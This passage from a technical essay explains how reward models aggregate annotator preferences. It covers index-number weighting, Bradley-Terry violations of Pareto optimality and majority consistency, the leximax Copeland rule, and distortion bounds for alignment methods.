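Suppose the doctor scores A, B and C at 1, 4 and 1, and annotator 2 scores all three at 1, with the same weights as before. Each annotator's common weight is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.45. The sums make B worth 2.5 times as much as A. They make C worth the same as A, which matches both annotators' scores. If every annotator values one item more than another, the first item's sum must be larger.

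Because the common weights are fixed, the doctor no longer counts for more on medical answers. The weights still depend on which items are in the set. Adding a copy of A, where the doctor has most of the weight, raises the doctor's common weight relative to annotator 2's, so B rises from 2.5 to 2.70 times A. Balk's survey reports that Gerardi's method, the matching index for volumes, fails partitioning and the tiny countries test.

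Sums that use the common weights also depend on the units each annotator uses, as Dutot's index depends on units. Using the same weights in a geometric mean avoids this problem.

Missing judgments are harder to deal with. An annotator who skipped one item has a weight of zero there, so the geometric mean of that annotator's weights is also zero, and the annotator loses influence on every item. In the three-response example, each annotator saw only two responses, so all of them would lose their influence.

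Abe and Rao found no systematic differences between their index and GEKS for household consumption in 174 countries. Annotators' weights and opinions may vary more between items than spending patterns do between countries, so the choice between the two indexes could matter more for annotation data. Their index is better suited to a small panel that scores every item than to a large, sparse dataset.

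### Reward models that overrule everyone

Bradley-Terry reward models can also reverse a unanimous preference, for a different reason. Luise Ge, Evi Micha and colleagues studied this in 2024 in a setting they call linear social choice. Each answer has a list of numerical features, and each annotator ranks answers by a weighted sum of these features, using their own weights. The reward must also be a single weighted sum of the features, so many final rankings are impossible.

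Pareto optimality requires the reward model to prefer one answer to another whenever all annotators do. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to match the majority's verdict on every pair whenever those verdicts form a single ranking that a weighted sum can produce. Bradley-Terry provably fails both requirements, as do many other methods that choose the reward by minimizing a convex loss.

A simplified version of their proof uses three answers with two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Suppose 60% of annotators score each answer by adding its two features, which gives 3, 2 and 0. The other 40% want as little as possible of the first feature, which gives scores of −2, −1 and 0. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's choices produces rewards that depend only on the first feature, in the ratio 2 to 1 to 0.

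We now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of c has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second. The majority prefers the copy to c because its total is higher, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first feature. The extra answers barely change the best-fitting reward, which still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so the copy scores lower than c.

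Without the restriction to weighted sums, Bradley-Terry satisfies Pareto optimality when annotators compare every pair equally often. It still fails majority consistency, as in the earlier example where adding C put B ahead of A.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler explanation of the failure. When annotators disagree, large rewards in either direction worsen the fit, which in effect limits how large the rewards can be. Within that limit, the fit depends mostly on comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, so the model can get a small difference wrong even if everyone agrees about it.

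Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For linear rewards, they show that Pareto optimality holds under suitable assumptions when the differences between compared answers are equally common in every direction and all the same size, but majority consistency can still fail. Real datasets are far from this ideal, though developers can move closer to it by choosing which pairs to show annotators or by reweighting the pairs.

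This matters less when there are many annotators, because, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, they are unlikely to be unanimous. They apply the result mainly to training with a few written principles, where each principle counts as a voter. A reward model could then score an answer higher than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

Ge, Micha and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both properties, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

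1. Record every pair on which all annotators agree. The final ranking must respect these preferences.
2. Give each answer one point for every other answer that it beats by majority vote.
3. Look for the answer with the most points that some weighted sum can put first, given the recorded preferences, and rank it first.
4. Fill the remaining places in the same way without changing the earlier ones.

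The rule also ranks an answer first if most annotators do, and an annotator who moves the winning answer up can't make it lose. A computer can work out the ranking in a reasonable time, but this requires the majority preference for every pair of answers, which typical reward data don't contain. The rule ignores the sizes of majorities, so a 51 to 49 split counts the same as a 99 to 1 split. Many different rewards produce the same ranking, and the rule doesn't determine which one to use, so a developer who wants to know how much better an answer is would need another method.

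*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a more practical compromise, an algorithm that learns a linear reward from incomplete preferences, even when they contain Condorcet cycles. The algorithm violates the two properties less often than linear Bradley-Terry does.

### How much value a choice-based ranking can lose

Properties such as Pareto optimality show that a method can make a mistake, but not how much value users lose as a result. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could give users to the average value they get from the policy the method chooses.

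Each user is assumed to value answers between 0 and 1 and to choose according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The log-odds of choosing one answer over another are β times the difference in their values, so a higher β means more reliable choices. With β = 5, a user who values X at 1 and Y at 0 chooses X 99% of the time. A user who values Y at 0.2 and X at 0 chooses Y 73% of the time, although the difference in value is only a fifth as large.

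Suppose 31% of users are of the first kind and 69% of the second. X then gets about 49% of the votes, so Y wins. But X is worth 0.31 to the average user and Y only 0.138, less than half as much.

Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 if each user makes only one comparison. For β = 5, the exact bound is 2.53. The bound applies to both GEKS on log-odds and Bradley-Terry, because it comes from missing information. Maximal lotteries, a method that picks answers at random with probabilities that no other mix can beat on average, achieves the bound. The Borda count, which gives the same order as Bradley-Terry, has a distortion of at least about β and at most on the order of β². Gölz and colleagues note that this also affects leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena.

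The difference is larger in training, where developers usually keep the new model close to the original one. Under this constraint, the worst-case distortion of standard reward-model training grows exponentially with β, and it can be unbounded if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. For Nash learning, the training version of maximal lotteries, the worst-case distortion stays at about β/2.

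These are worst cases, and results on ordinary data may be much better. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a newer paper by Oko, Haghtalab and others, with a title describing standard training as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The lower bound also applies only to choices, not to stated ratios or payments.
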